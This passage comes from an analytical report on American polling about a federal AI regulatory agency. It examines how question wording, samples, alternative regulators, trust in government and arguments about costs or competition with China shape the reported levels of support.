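The first three tasks are hard to object to, and only the fourth gives the agency power over companies. The Program based its original 2024 proposal on Senator Bennet's bill for a digital platform commission, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page, but left out the power to write binding rules. The agency in the survey would recommend regulations to Congress and the executive branch, and enforce the ones they adopted. Nothing in the description would let it license a developer or block a model. The 80 percent result is therefore good evidence of support for a body that watches, advises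 and enforces, but not for the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023.

Listing an agency's useful tasks in the question probably raises support, but pollsters do not seem to have asked the question with and without such a list. The Vanderbilt poll points that way, with 62 percent supporting a federal agency to regulate AI and 77 percent supporting a team of government technology experts who would help agencies use AI to improve public services and advise them on applying existing laws. The same people answered both questions, and could only choose support or oppose. The second question named the benefits, but it also described advisers instead of a regulator, so the 15-point gap can't all be attributed to the wording.

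The Program for Public Consultation also found high support for every other AI proposal in its national survey. Support for the proposals, including the agency, ranged from 74 percent for letting the government audit AI programs that make critical decisions to 86 percent for labels on deepfakes. Either Americans like almost every kind of AI regulation, or this style of question makes it easy to say yes.

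The pattern extends well beyond AI. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), majorities of both parties nationally agreed on 106 policies. The Program chose which policies to ask about because earlier surveys had shown majorities of both parties in favor of them. That choice makes so many large majorities less surprising, but it doesn't inflate the 80 percent figure, which comes from a new sample.

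The Program is known for briefing people and showing them arguments on both sides before they decide. It did this in 2024, when 74 percent favored an agency, but its release on the 2026 surveys describes no such arguments. The 80 percent figure is therefore not evidence that support held up after people read the case against an agency.

In the summer surveys, support ranged from 75 to 83 percent across the 39 states and districts. The Program interviewed at least 600 people in each state and 400 in each district, so if true support had been 79 percent everywhere, chance alone would have spread the results over about eight points. The figures therefore give little reason to think that an agency is more popular in some of these places than in others. But they make it unlikely that a majority in any of these places opposes the idea as the Program described it, unless the online panels were badly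 unrepresentative.

For these surveys, the Program sampled adults, many of whom do not vote, but the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported the results as a finding about voters in political battlegrounds. The Program's testing proposal covered only AI programs that make decisions such as whether to approve a health insurance claim or hire someone, but the story described it as a test to ensure that AI models are safe.

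In the 2025 version of that proposal, a program that failed the test would not be "approved for general use". This requirement is much like a license to release, but it would apply based on what the software is used for, such as hiring or lending, while the licensing proposals for frontier models apply based on how capable a model is. A company could release a new general-purpose model without a test as long as nobody was going to use it for such decisions.

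### "A federal agency", "new" and "bipartisan"

Monmouth and Vanderbilt both asked about having "a federal agency" regulate AI. An existing agency could do that, so someone who wanted the Federal Trade Commission to police AI, and no new agency, could have said yes to either poll. Monmouth nevertheless described its result as majority support for a "general proposal for an AI regulatory agency", which sounds more like a new body. The Vanderbilt group's summary was closer to its question.

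The Program for Public Consultation poll that specified a new agency and the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll that asked about creating one are the polls to cite for a claim that the public wants a new AI agency. There was little such polling to cite between early 2024 and early 2026. The Program's 2025 survey, summarized in *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, instead covered testing, audits, deepfakes and autonomous weapons.

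Both of the 2026 polls found more support than any of the 2023 polls, but this is weak evidence that people prefer a new agency to an old one. The later polls also came after three years of AI news and described the agency in more attractive terms. These differences make it impossible to tell whether the word "new" reduced support, as it might by suggesting more staff and spending.

"Bipartisan" is probably one of those attractive terms. It could mean a commission with seats for both parties, which is how Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission, or an agency that both parties voted to create. Either meaning reassures people that the opposing party would not control the agency. Respondents who distrust the current government might accept a bipartisan agency but reject one that answers to the president.

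In the same Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74 percent supported the bipartisan agency, but only 58 percent said there should be more AI regulation. At least 16 percent of voters must have wanted the agency without saying they wanted more regulation. Some may have hoped it would apply existing rules more fairly, and others may have responded mainly to the word "bipartisan". But the Program for Public Consultation found 80 percent support without using that word.

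The HarrisX release gives neither the full question nor the share opposed. Some other questions in the series seem to have allowed only two answers. In November, for example, voters split 49 to 51 on whether to end hostilities with Iran or continue a blockade. If the agency question also allowed only two answers, 74 percent support means 26 percent were opposed. If it offered "not sure" as well, opposition was lower and the margin of support was wider.

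### Support for regulation and change over time

Two polls taken two months apart found more support for regulating AI in general than for creating a federal agency, though people often cite the first as if it were the second. In a November 2022 poll by Harris and the nonprofit research organization MITRE, 82 percent agreed that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection", according to Voice of the People. Two months later, Monmouth found 55 percent in favor of a federal agency. The Harris and MITRE statement was easy to agree with because it named a benefit and no regulator.

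In a 2023 Ipsos poll, 87 percent of respondents thought the government should have a role in overseeing AI, but 49 percent wanted a minor role and only 38 percent a major one. Many of those who wanted a minor role might think a dedicated agency excessive, or they might be content with a small one. The 87 percent total therefore doesn't measure support for an agency.

Support for regulating AI has also grown since the early polls. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent of respondents wanted more AI regulation in October 2026, up six points since December 2025, while 12 percent wanted less. Support for a federal AI agency in the Program for Public Consultation's polling also rose six points between 2024 and 2026, although the change in the survey's design may explain some of that increase.

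Support for an AI agency has probably grown, but by much less than the 25 points between Monmouth's 55 percent and the Program's 80 percent. Elsey and Moss had already found 70 percent support by April 2023, and measuring from their poll gives a rise of 10 points.

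## A new agency compared with existing agencies, states and companies

People who support an AI agency in a poll may still prefer another way of overseeing AI, because a support-or-oppose question lets them approve of several rival ideas. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters, 74 percent favored a federal agency, and voters also wanted the United States to help set up an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects. Some of them may want both agencies, but others would presumably settle for one, and their answers don't show which one they would choose.

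Domestic alternatives to a new federal agency include giving existing agencies more power, enforcing existing laws, leaving AI to the states and letting companies set their own standards. A witness at the 2023 Senate hearing where Altman testified argued for using existing regulators, so pollsters could have asked about that option from the start.

### New or existing agencies

Good polls that ask the public to choose between a new AI agency and existing ones are hard to find. Monmouth, Elsey and Moss, the AI Policy Institute, Vanderbilt and the Program for Public Consultation all asked about an agency without offering another regulator as an alternative. Industry groups and free-market institutes have a motive to ask people to choose between the two, and one of them may have done so.

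The September 2023 poll in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *VPA AI Polling Report* (2023) comes fairly close to comparing a new agency with existing ones. It asked about both a federal agency (62 percent support) and a team of experts to advise existing agencies (77 percent). At least 15 percent of respondents must therefore have supported the experts but not the agency, and at least 39 percent must have supported both. The poll did not ask respondents to choose between the two.

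The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 questions about the existing federal testing program don't show whether people prefer a new agency to existing ones either, because a person can want to keep the testing office and also create a new agency.

One survey offered a new agency alongside other regulators, but it questioned computer science professors at leading American research universities. Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* reports that 37 percent favored a new "Department of AI", 22 percent a global organization or treaty, 16 percent Congress, 4 percent the White House and 3 percent the private sector. Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) reported the result under a headline saying that experts favor a new US agency. The new department was the most popular answer, but most of the professors did not choose it. Neither account lists existing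 agencies among the answers.

A decisive poll would need to keep the powers the same and vary only who holds them. Otherwise, people who picked a new agency might be picking stricter rules. The question could say that Congress has decided to require safety tests for the most advanced AI models, then ask who should run the tests: a new federal agency that deals only with AI, or existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Commerce Department, with extra staff and authority. The two descriptions should be about equally long and appear in random order, with a "not sure" option. A follow-up question could compare the more popular choice with enforcing current law without new powers.

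The sample would also have to be fairly large. When a share *p*₁ of respondents gives one answer and *p*₂ gives another, the margin of error on the gap between them is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n}}$$

If 45 percent of respondents chose a new agency and 40 percent chose existing ones, the margin of error on that 5-point lead would be 5.7 points with 1,000 respondents, so the lead could be due to chance. With 2,500 respondents, the margin would be 3.6 points, which is smaller than the lead.

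### Government or companies

Pollsters have more often asked whether the government or the companies should be in charge. Change Research conducted the earliest of these polls in May 2023 for the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of big technology companies, and asked about the "driving force" behind AI policy (*Nationwide Survey Toplines May 2023*, 2023). In December 2025, Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

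Two more surveys followed. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center published *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), and Verasight, a survey company that paid for its own poll, published *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

The last column of the table counts only people who chose either some part of government or the companies. All figures are percentages.

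| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents chose | Answers | Government's share against companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project | May 2023; 1,208 registered voters | The "driving force" behind AI policy | Congress 41, technology companies 20 | 67 |
| Fox News, via Balara | December 12–15, 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28, state governments 26, Congress 24, president 11, no regulation about 10 | 69 |
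| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026; 1,330 adult citizens | Which level of government should lead | Federal government 52, state governments 15, not sure 33 | – |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Who should set safety standards and check them | Federal government 62, companies 24, not sure 14 | 72 |
| Verasight | June 18–19, 2026; 1,690 adults | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes | Government 49, companies 16, not sure 35 | 75 |

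In each of the four polls that offered both government and companies as answers, between 67 and 75 percent of the people who chose one or the other chose government. These results are surprisingly close, given that the polls span three years and had very different sponsors and questions.

The wording of some questions favoured government. In the Tech Oversight Project's question, Congress "represents the public interest", while companies might be driven "solely by the profit motives", though the option for companies also credited them with deep expertise. The AI Policy Institute gave an argument for each side, but its company-led option had companies "themselves evaluating whether they are meeting those standards", which would reassure few people. An option that combined company standards with an outside auditor might have drawn more support.

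Tech Oversight Project's *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI* (2023) also overstates its result. The ratio in the title is correct, but only 41 percent of voters chose Congress, and 39 percent chose neither Congress nor the companies. The release's finding that 54 percent wanted Congress to take swift action on AI is better evidence of majority support for a law.

A September 2026 poll shows how far a sponsor can tilt the choice offered to voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that voters in both parties agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Neither group is a regulator, so the result is little evidence of who voters think should write or enforce the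 rules.

In Verasight's survey, 80 percent of respondents supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk", but only 49 percent of the same sample said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with companies about safety. At least 31 percent therefore supported the first without also saying the second. The gap is probably due in part to the "not sure" option, which 35 percent chose on the second question. The first question also assumed that someone had already found a risk, and it is easier to trust officials to act on a known danger than to settle a dispute about safety.

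That blocking power is weaker than a license, as are the suspension orders in the FRONTIER Act. The survey also found 89 percent support for independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, but the reviewer would be a third party and not necessarily a government office.

Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to judge whether a particular model was safe, the US government or the AI company Anthropic. Thirty percent chose the government and 14 percent Anthropic, while 56 percent said they did not know enough about the situation. The government's two-to-one lead matches the other polls, but it would be misleading to report it as what Americans think, because most respondents chose neither.

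Age differences are consistent across the two polls. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 35 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred company-led standards, compared with 15 percent of those 65 and over. Fox found younger voters more inclined towards the tech industry and older ones towards Congress. The results for women conflict, so neither is a sound basis for an argument. Fox found women leaning towards the industry and men towards Congress, while in the institute's poll 30 percent of men and 19 percent of women preferred company-led standards.

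### Washington or the states

The Annenberg survey asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and 33 percent were unsure. The center's topline report describes the sample as a probability-based online panel, which makes this stronger evidence than a similar result from an opt-in panel. Even if every unsure respondent had chosen the states, the federal government would still have led by 52 percent to 48.

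But "the federal government" covers Congress, the president, existing departments and any new agency, so the 52 percent does not measure support for a new agency. In the same survey, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent said it had done about the right amount and 8 percent said too much.

The states did much better in the Fox poll, where 26 percent chose them and 35 percent chose either Congress or the president. The Fox question split the federal side into two political institutions, so the states were the only government option left for people who disliked both. Fox also offered the tech industry as an answer, which Annenberg did not, and some people who chose it might have preferred the federal government to the states if those had been the only options.

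The AI Policy Institute's June survey suggests that many people see state regulation as a stopgap. Half of likely voters said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation. Another 20 percent said states should be allowed to set their own AI regulations, 16 percent said they should not be allowed to regulate AI, and 14 percent were unsure. The 70 percent who would let states act now are consistent with Annenberg's 52 to 15 result, because people can want Washington to lead and still want California or New York to act in the meantime.

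### Why Fox's split and the majorities for an agency can both be true

The Fox poll seems at first to conflict with the 74 to 80 percent support for an agency in 2026. No option in the Fox poll got more than 28 percent, and the tech industry came first. Fox reported in its headline that voters "don't know who should steer".

The industry came first in the Fox poll, but its 4-point lead over Congress could be chance, because the lead has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Support for government looks small in that poll because it was split among the states, Congress and the president. Together they drew 61 percent, almost the same as the 62 percent who preferred government-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

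The answers Balara lists don't include an agency. Congress is not a good substitute, because it would not run an agency day to day. A voter who wanted an AI agency could reasonably have answered "Congress", since only Congress can pass the law creating one, or "the president", who appoints the heads of most agencies. Some may have disliked both answers and chosen the states or the industry.

The results are consistent only if many people who did not choose government would still support a federal agency. Even if all 61 percent who chose some part of government would support one, reaching 74 percent would take another 13 points from the remaining 39 percent, most of whom chose the tech industry or no regulation. Reaching 80 percent would take 19 points, or about half of that group. Some people who chose the states would probably oppose a federal agency, so the number needed from the 39 percent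 would be higher.

This is plausible, because people can name the industry as the best overseer without opposing an agency. Similarly, in the Verasight survey, many people who did not choose the government as the usual decision-maker still supported a federal blocking power. If so, a good part of the 80 percent would find an agency acceptable but not prefer it. If a question offered an agency alongside Congress, the states and the industry, almost certainly fewer than 80 percent would choose the agency, and perhaps fewer than half.

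Dislike of particular politicians may also have lowered the federal results in the Fox poll. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which most voters thought that both the Trump administration and Congress were taking AI risks too lightly, yet wanted the government to write new regulations. In a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, published as *Trump and AI* (2026), 19 percent approved of the president's handling of AI policy and 52 percent disapproved. These polls show that people can want federal rules while having little confidence in the officials who would write them, but both came at least nine months after Fox's, so they can't show what voters felt in December 2025.

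Fox questioned registered voters drawn from a voter file, mostly by telephone, while the Program for Public Consultation surveyed adults online. These differences may have affected the results somewhat, but the difference in the questions is enough to explain the apparent conflict.

### An experiment that varies the regulator

The seven-country study by Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages whose features the researchers set at random. Varying several features at once gives a better indication of how much people care about the regulator, which questions about the regulator alone cannot show.

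Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The researchers set each proposal's purpose, regulator ("government authorities" or "technology firms") and level at random, but never paired two identical proposals. Because the regulator was assigned at random, any difference in how often people chose proposals with government or company regulators must be due to the regulator, apart from sampling error.

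Across all seven countries, giving the job to technology firms lowered a proposal's chance of being chosen by 2.9 percentage points. The effect varied by subject:

- In policing, proposals from firms did 4.6 points worse than proposals from governments.
- In warfare they did 3.4 points worse.
- In the workplace they did 0.6 points worse, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the experiment found no clear preference.

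The gap between policing and the workplace is too large to be chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more willing to let firms regulate AI at work because firms use it there. Policing is already a government job, so it may seem odd for technology companies to write its rules. These explanations are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. Views on the workplace also varied by country, and respondents in Brazil and South Africa slightly preferred firms to governments.

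For the American sample of 2,012 people, the study's estimates give the approximate chance that someone would choose a proposal:

$$0.428 + 0.168\,S - 0.028\,F + 0.004\,I$$

Here *S* is 1 if the proposal puts safety first, *F* is 1 if technology firms develop it, and *I* is 1 if the rules are international; otherwise each is 0. National safety rules written by firms would therefore win about 57 percent of the time, and national innovation rules written by the government about 43 percent. Americans gave the purpose of the rules roughly six times as much weight as who wrote them.

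This effect of less than 3 points looks tiny beside the AI Policy Institute's 62 to 24 result for government-led standards. Part of the gap arises because both proposals had the same kind of regulator in about 43 percent of the pairs, so the regulator couldn't affect the choice. Careless answers also push effects towards zero, and 43.5 percent of the Americans failed a deliberately difficult attention check, though excluding them changed the overall results little. Even so, the comparison suggests that the preference for government over companies is widespread but not very strong, and that many people would give it up to get rules with the purpose they want.

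International cooperation on AI rules is also an example of a policy that is popular on its own but not clearly preferred to an alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 55 percent supported and 26 percent opposed working with other countries on shared safety standards. But in the experiment, Americans showed no clear preference between international and national rules. The two studies asked somewhat different questions, but support for a new federal agency could similarly shrink if respondents could choose existing agencies instead.

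The experiment did not cover the release of frontier models, and "government authorities" could mean a new agency or an existing one. A researcher could adapt the design fairly easily by varying whether the regulator is a new agency, an existing department, a state or a company, and separately varying whether it can advise, fine or refuse a license. This would measure how much people care whether the regulator is a new agency, apart from what powers it has.

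Across the seven countries, the preference for government authority was 8.6 points stronger among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Most professors belong to the first group, which is another reason the computer scientists' support for a Department of AI may not reflect public opinion.

### Trust in government and in AI companies

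Americans tend to choose government over AI companies without trusting it much. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents' trust averaged 3.1 for governments and 3.4 for companies, but their agreement that governments have the power to enforce AI regulations effectively averaged 4.8. People may support a regulator because they think it has the power to act, even if they doubt it will act well.

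Some voters who distrust companies also do not support a federal agency. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll, 82 percent did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, according to Axios, but 56 percent supported a federal agency. At least 26 percent of voters therefore did not trust the executives and did not support an agency.

Bullock and colleagues tested whether trust predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. They compared people who were alike in other measured respects, including age, income and political orientation. The figures below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. A figure of 0.16 means that a person one standard deviation higher in trust was 0.16 standard deviations higher in support.

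| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear effect |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk from AI | +0.49 | +0.59 |

Fear of AI predicted support for restrictions far better than any kind of trust. The figure for government should be read with caution because the measure combined trust with belief in the government's power to regulate. When the researchers used only the trust question, the figure for slowing AI fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

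People who trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing AI (a simple correlation of −0.28), because they also tended to trust AI companies and the technology itself. Greater trust in government went with more support for restrictions only among people with similar levels of trust in the companies and their products. The survey cannot show that trust causes support, and supporting a slowdown or a ban is not the same as supporting an agency.

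Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government did not predict whether people thought AI needed regulation, but people who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for government as the regulator. People who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference for government, though they still slightly favored it. If Americans lost confidence in Washington, they might still want AI rules but find a federal agency less attractive. To check whether control of the agency matters, a pollster could ask half of a sample about an independent commission with members from both parties, and the other half about an office whose head the president can fire.

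## Whether support survives costs, delays and competition with China

Most polls on an AI agency mention no drawbacks. Monmouth and Vanderbilt, for example, each described a federal regulator in a few words and left respondents to think of any drawbacks themselves. People who say yes to such a question may change their minds once an opponent explains the policy's downsides.

The most direct test is an online survey of 3,610 registered voters that the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran on February 16–23, 2024. The Program briefed people on AI and showed them arguments for and against each proposal before asking for a decision. The Program says experts from both sides of the debate reviewed the text to check that it was balanced and contained the strongest arguments in use.

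### How voters judged the case against an agency

The briefing began with the benefits of AI, such as new drugs, earlier detection of tumors and several trillion dollars of economic growth. It then covered harms AI had already caused, including biased decisions, false information and stolen data. It also described some experts' fears that AI could escape human control, and noted that other experts consider them exaggerated.

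When respondents reached the question about the new agency, they learned that various federal agencies were already handling AI problems in their own fields. The new agency would instead take a "preventative and comprehensive approach." Its four tasks ranged from monitoring AI to enforcing regulations, and the Program listed the same four in 2026.

Respondents then rated four arguments, two on each side. The Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the full text and the scores. The table summarizes the arguments in the order respondents saw them, with figures in percent.

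| Side | Argument | Very convincing | Very or somewhat convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | A single agency with many kinds of expertise could look ahead and catch problems that fall between existing agencies | 41.5 | 84.5 |
| Against | Existing agencies already oversee every area where AI is used, and a new one would be a "massive bureaucracy" that over-regulates and stifles innovation | 19.6 | 51.0 |
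| For | A single agency would help the United States lead in setting global standards | 36.8 | 79.8 |
| Against | Corporations could lobby and influence one agency more easily than several | 22.4 | 61.2 |

In the final decision, 73.8 percent favored the agency and 25.7 percent opposed it.

Many voters therefore found an argument against the agency convincing and still supported it. For the lobbying argument, they made up at least 35 percent of voters, because 61 and 74 add up to 135, which is 35 more than 100. For the bureaucracy argument, the minimum is about 25 percent.

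However, voters who call an argument convincing don't commit themselves to much. At least 10 percent of voters found the argument about looking ahead convincing but did not favor the agency. Most of those who accepted the opposing arguments found them only "somewhat" convincing. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Program's director, Steven Kull, concluded that Americans are wary of regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. The scores fit that conclusion, but they could also mean that people see some merit in almost any well-written argument.

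Some of the support was lukewarm. On the Program's 0-to-10 scale, 67 percent of voters rated the agency above 5, and 15 percent rated it exactly 5, or "just tolerable". If everyone above 5 favored the agency and everyone below 5 opposed it, the 74 percent in favor included about half of those who found it just tolerable.

The Program asked voters for a decision only once, after they had read the arguments for and against an agency, with the opposing arguments last. The survey therefore does not show whether support survived the arguments, because nobody knows how many of the same voters would have favored an agency beforehand.

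Earlier parts of the questionnaire may have raised support for the agency. Respondents had read that a fraud-detection program wrongly accused thousands of people claiming unemployment benefits, and that health insurers' programs wrongly denied treatment to hundreds of thousands. They had also just considered several other AI regulations and supported most of them by wide margins. In a real campaign, the agency's opponents would choose some of the examples people hear.

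About three-quarters of voters in the survey backed a new agency after reading two arguments against it. Both arguments defended the current division of work among several agencies. Voters could not choose to strengthen that arrangement instead, for instance by giving the Federal Trade Commission more money or authority.

None of the four arguments explicitly mentioned the cost to taxpayers, a delay to new products, the burden on small companies or competition with China. The bureaucracy argument hinted at spending and slower innovation but gave no figure for either. The 74 percent is therefore good evidence that support for an agency can withstand complaints about red tape and lobbying, but little evidence of how it would hold up against the China argument.

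### Comparing 2024 with 2026

*The National Common Ground*, from the Program for Public Consultation, reports that 80 percent of respondents in a February 2026 survey supported a federal AI agency. These respondents almost certainly saw no arguments, because the publication lists their result separately from a "Survey with Briefing and Pro-Con Argument".

The results for the Program's other AI proposals give a reason to doubt that the arguments lowered support for the agency by six points. The table shows the percentage in favor of each proposal, with the 2026 figures from the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). In 2025, the Program did not ask about the agency or the treaty on large-scale AI.

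| Proposal | 2024, with briefing and arguments | 2025, with briefing and arguments | 2026, short question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal AI agency | 74 | – | 80 |
| Tests for new AI programs that make important decisions | 81 | 79 | 78 |
| Audits of such programs already in use | 77 | 78 | 74 |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83 | 80 | 86 |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84 | 80 | 82 |
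| Treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 77 | – | 77 |
| Treaty against fully autonomous weapons | 81 | 74 | 79 |

Only the agency and the deepfake labels had more support in 2026 than in 2024. Support for four other proposals fell by two or three points, and support for the treaty on large-scale AI did not change. If leaving out the arguments generally raised support, most proposals should have gained. The result for audits is weaker evidence because the Program showed no separate arguments about them in 2024 or 2025, although the audit question came straight after the debate on testing.

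Support for the agency rose by too much for chance alone to explain. Based on the Program's stated margins of error, chance could account for a difference of up to about 3.4 points between the two surveys. Public support may have grown by 2026, or the opposing arguments in 2024 may have reduced support for the agency more than opposing arguments reduced support for the other proposals. Changes in the survey may also have contributed, since the 2026 question left out the reminder that existing agencies were already at work, and the 2026 sample included adults who are not registered to vote.

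The two surveys cannot separate these explanations, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of hearing both sides. Support was high both with the arguments and without them, so the majority for this kind of agency probably does not depend on leaving out the objections.

### Higher prices and slower innovation

The Program's proposal for testing AI programs that make important decisions is more like licensing than its proposed agency is, and respondents read more about the costs of testing. In both 2024 and 2025, the Program showed them five arguments against the tests and five in favor.

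The figures below are the percentages who found each opposing argument very or somewhat convincing.

| Argument against the tests | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Caution would slow development, hurt innovation and raise costs that businesses pass on to consumers | 51 | 60 |
| Private companies can address risks faster than the government | 59 | 64 |
| Existing laws already make companies liable for harm | 56 | 62 |
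| Companies that harm customers lose business, so the market will solve the problem | 49 | 59 |
| Federal officials would gain excessive power and could build their own bias into the tests | 66 | 69 |

Between 2024 and 2025, all five objections became more persuasive, by 3 to 10 points, and four of the five arguments in favor became less persuasive, by 3 to 5 points. Yet the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes support for the tests as barely changed, at 79 percent, down from 81. Part of the shift in the arguments' scores may come from the change in sample, from registered voters in 2024 to all adults in 2025.

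People may believe that regulation has drawbacks and still consider it worthwhile. In 2025, at least 39 percent of adults must have accepted the argument about prices and innovation and still favored the tests. Alternatively, people's opinions of the arguments may have little to do with their decisions. In that case, a survey full of arguments is a poorer measure of the strength of support than it appears.

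The argument about prices also combined several costs and gave no amounts. People who accept in principle that regulation raises prices might object to a particular increase. The tests also covered software that decides who gets a loan or a job, whose possible victims are easy to imagine. A license for a general-purpose model might seem less obviously worth the money.

The arguments about the tests and the agency left out what the government would spend, how many months products would be delayed and what would happen to small companies. These omissions matter especially for licensing because the wait for approval would be its most visible drawback, and a fixed cost of applying would burden the smallest developers most. A pollster could tell different random groups of respondents that a license would delay each new model by one month, six months or a year, and see how far support falls. The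 same method would work for an agency's annual budget.

### Safety or speed

Other pollsters have asked people to choose between safety and speed without a long briefing. The results are lopsided:

- In a Fox News poll from December 2025, about 8 in 10 voters wanted AI developed carefully, and 2 in 10 wanted it developed fast.
- Around 8 in 10 voters put protecting the public interest ahead of innovation in a poll that Fox News (2026) ran on May 15–18.
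- In September 2026, 76 percent of likely voters said they prioritized safety when it came to AI and 12 percent said innovation, according to *Trump and AI*.

The answers are impressively consistent, but these questions measure people's priorities more than their willingness to make sacrifices. Respondents can choose appealing words like "safety", "careful" and "the public interest" without giving anything up. Someone who puts safety first might still think a six-month wait for every new model is too long.

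In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, respondents chose more active government review over helping companies develop AI quickly by 69 percent to 19. That choice is closer to a real policy, but the review included no power to block a model, so respondents may have had only a short delay in mind.

The preference for safety looks weaker in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, where Americans were about 17 points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. The design understates preferences somewhat, but the effect is still much smaller than a lead of 76 to 12. This suggests that single questions exaggerate how one-sided opinion is.

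### Competition with China

Swartz (2026) notes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI. The polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off on April 3–7, 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

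A Change Research survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025 found a similar majority for stricter rules at home, even if those rules made American companies less competitive globally. Swartz gives no percentages for either result, so these findings support only the claim that more than half of voters chose stricter rules.

In the March 2025 survey, a majority of voters also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a survey of 2,000 Americans that likewise found broad agreement that American leadership matters. Many people therefore take the prospect of losing the lead seriously, which makes the majority for stricter rules more meaningful.

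In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could call every aim important, so they did not have to choose between them. But the gap of roughly 30 points suggests that many would give up innovation or competition with China before human control.

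A survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, shows that the China argument can reduce support for limits on AI development. At first, 66 percent of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. The group then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for limits fell to 50 percent, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33 percent.

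At least 16 percent of respondents must have changed their answer. That is a large effect for a few sentences about China, though the survey's design probably made it larger. Someone who hears the same question twice, with a warning about China in between, may guess that the pollster expects a different answer. Respondents also do not seem to have heard a counterargument, such as that American safety rules might keep dangerous models out of Chinese hands too. The survey is undated but seems to be from 2024 or earlier, and opinion on AI has moved since then.

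The New Majority survey and the Change Research polls are easier to reconcile than they look, because in both, more people chose limits or stricter rules than the alternative, even when the question mentioned China. The New Majority survey also measured opinion before and after the argument, while Change Research's published results include no such comparison. The Change Research majority might have been much larger if the question had left China out.

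Another weakness of questions about America's lead is that much of the public doesn't believe the lead exists. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted June 22–28, 2026, Americans were three times as likely to say that China is more advanced in AI as to say that the United States is, although many were not sure. A voter who thinks China is already ahead may feel that the United States has no lead to lose through stricter rules, or may worry about falling further behind. It is hard to tell which reaction is more common, and therefore whether the premise raises or lowers support for regulation.

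### Loading a trade-off question

A pollster can describe the same trade-off in ways that make either side look sensible. The Program for Public Consultation did this openly when it wrote arguments for and against its testing plan. Two of them include the claim that caution slows innovation but reach opposite conclusions. The percentages are again the shares of respondents who found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

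| Wording | Conclusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution is worthwhile "even if it means slowing down some innovation" | Require tests | 84 | 84 |
| "Being so cautious will hurt innovation and we could lose out" on many possible benefits | Don't require tests | 51 | 60 |

The wording in favor of tests compares slower innovation with having to clean up a "huge mess" later, while the wording against them compares caution with the benefits people would miss. These phrases alone do not explain the gap, because the full arguments also differed in other ways. One included an accusation that corporations were reckless, and the other included a warning about higher prices.

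The same people rated both opposing arguments, and the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 figures mean that at least 44 percent found both convincing. A poll that showed those people only one argument could get them to agree with either conclusion, depending on which one it showed. The Program showed them both arguments before asking for a decision.

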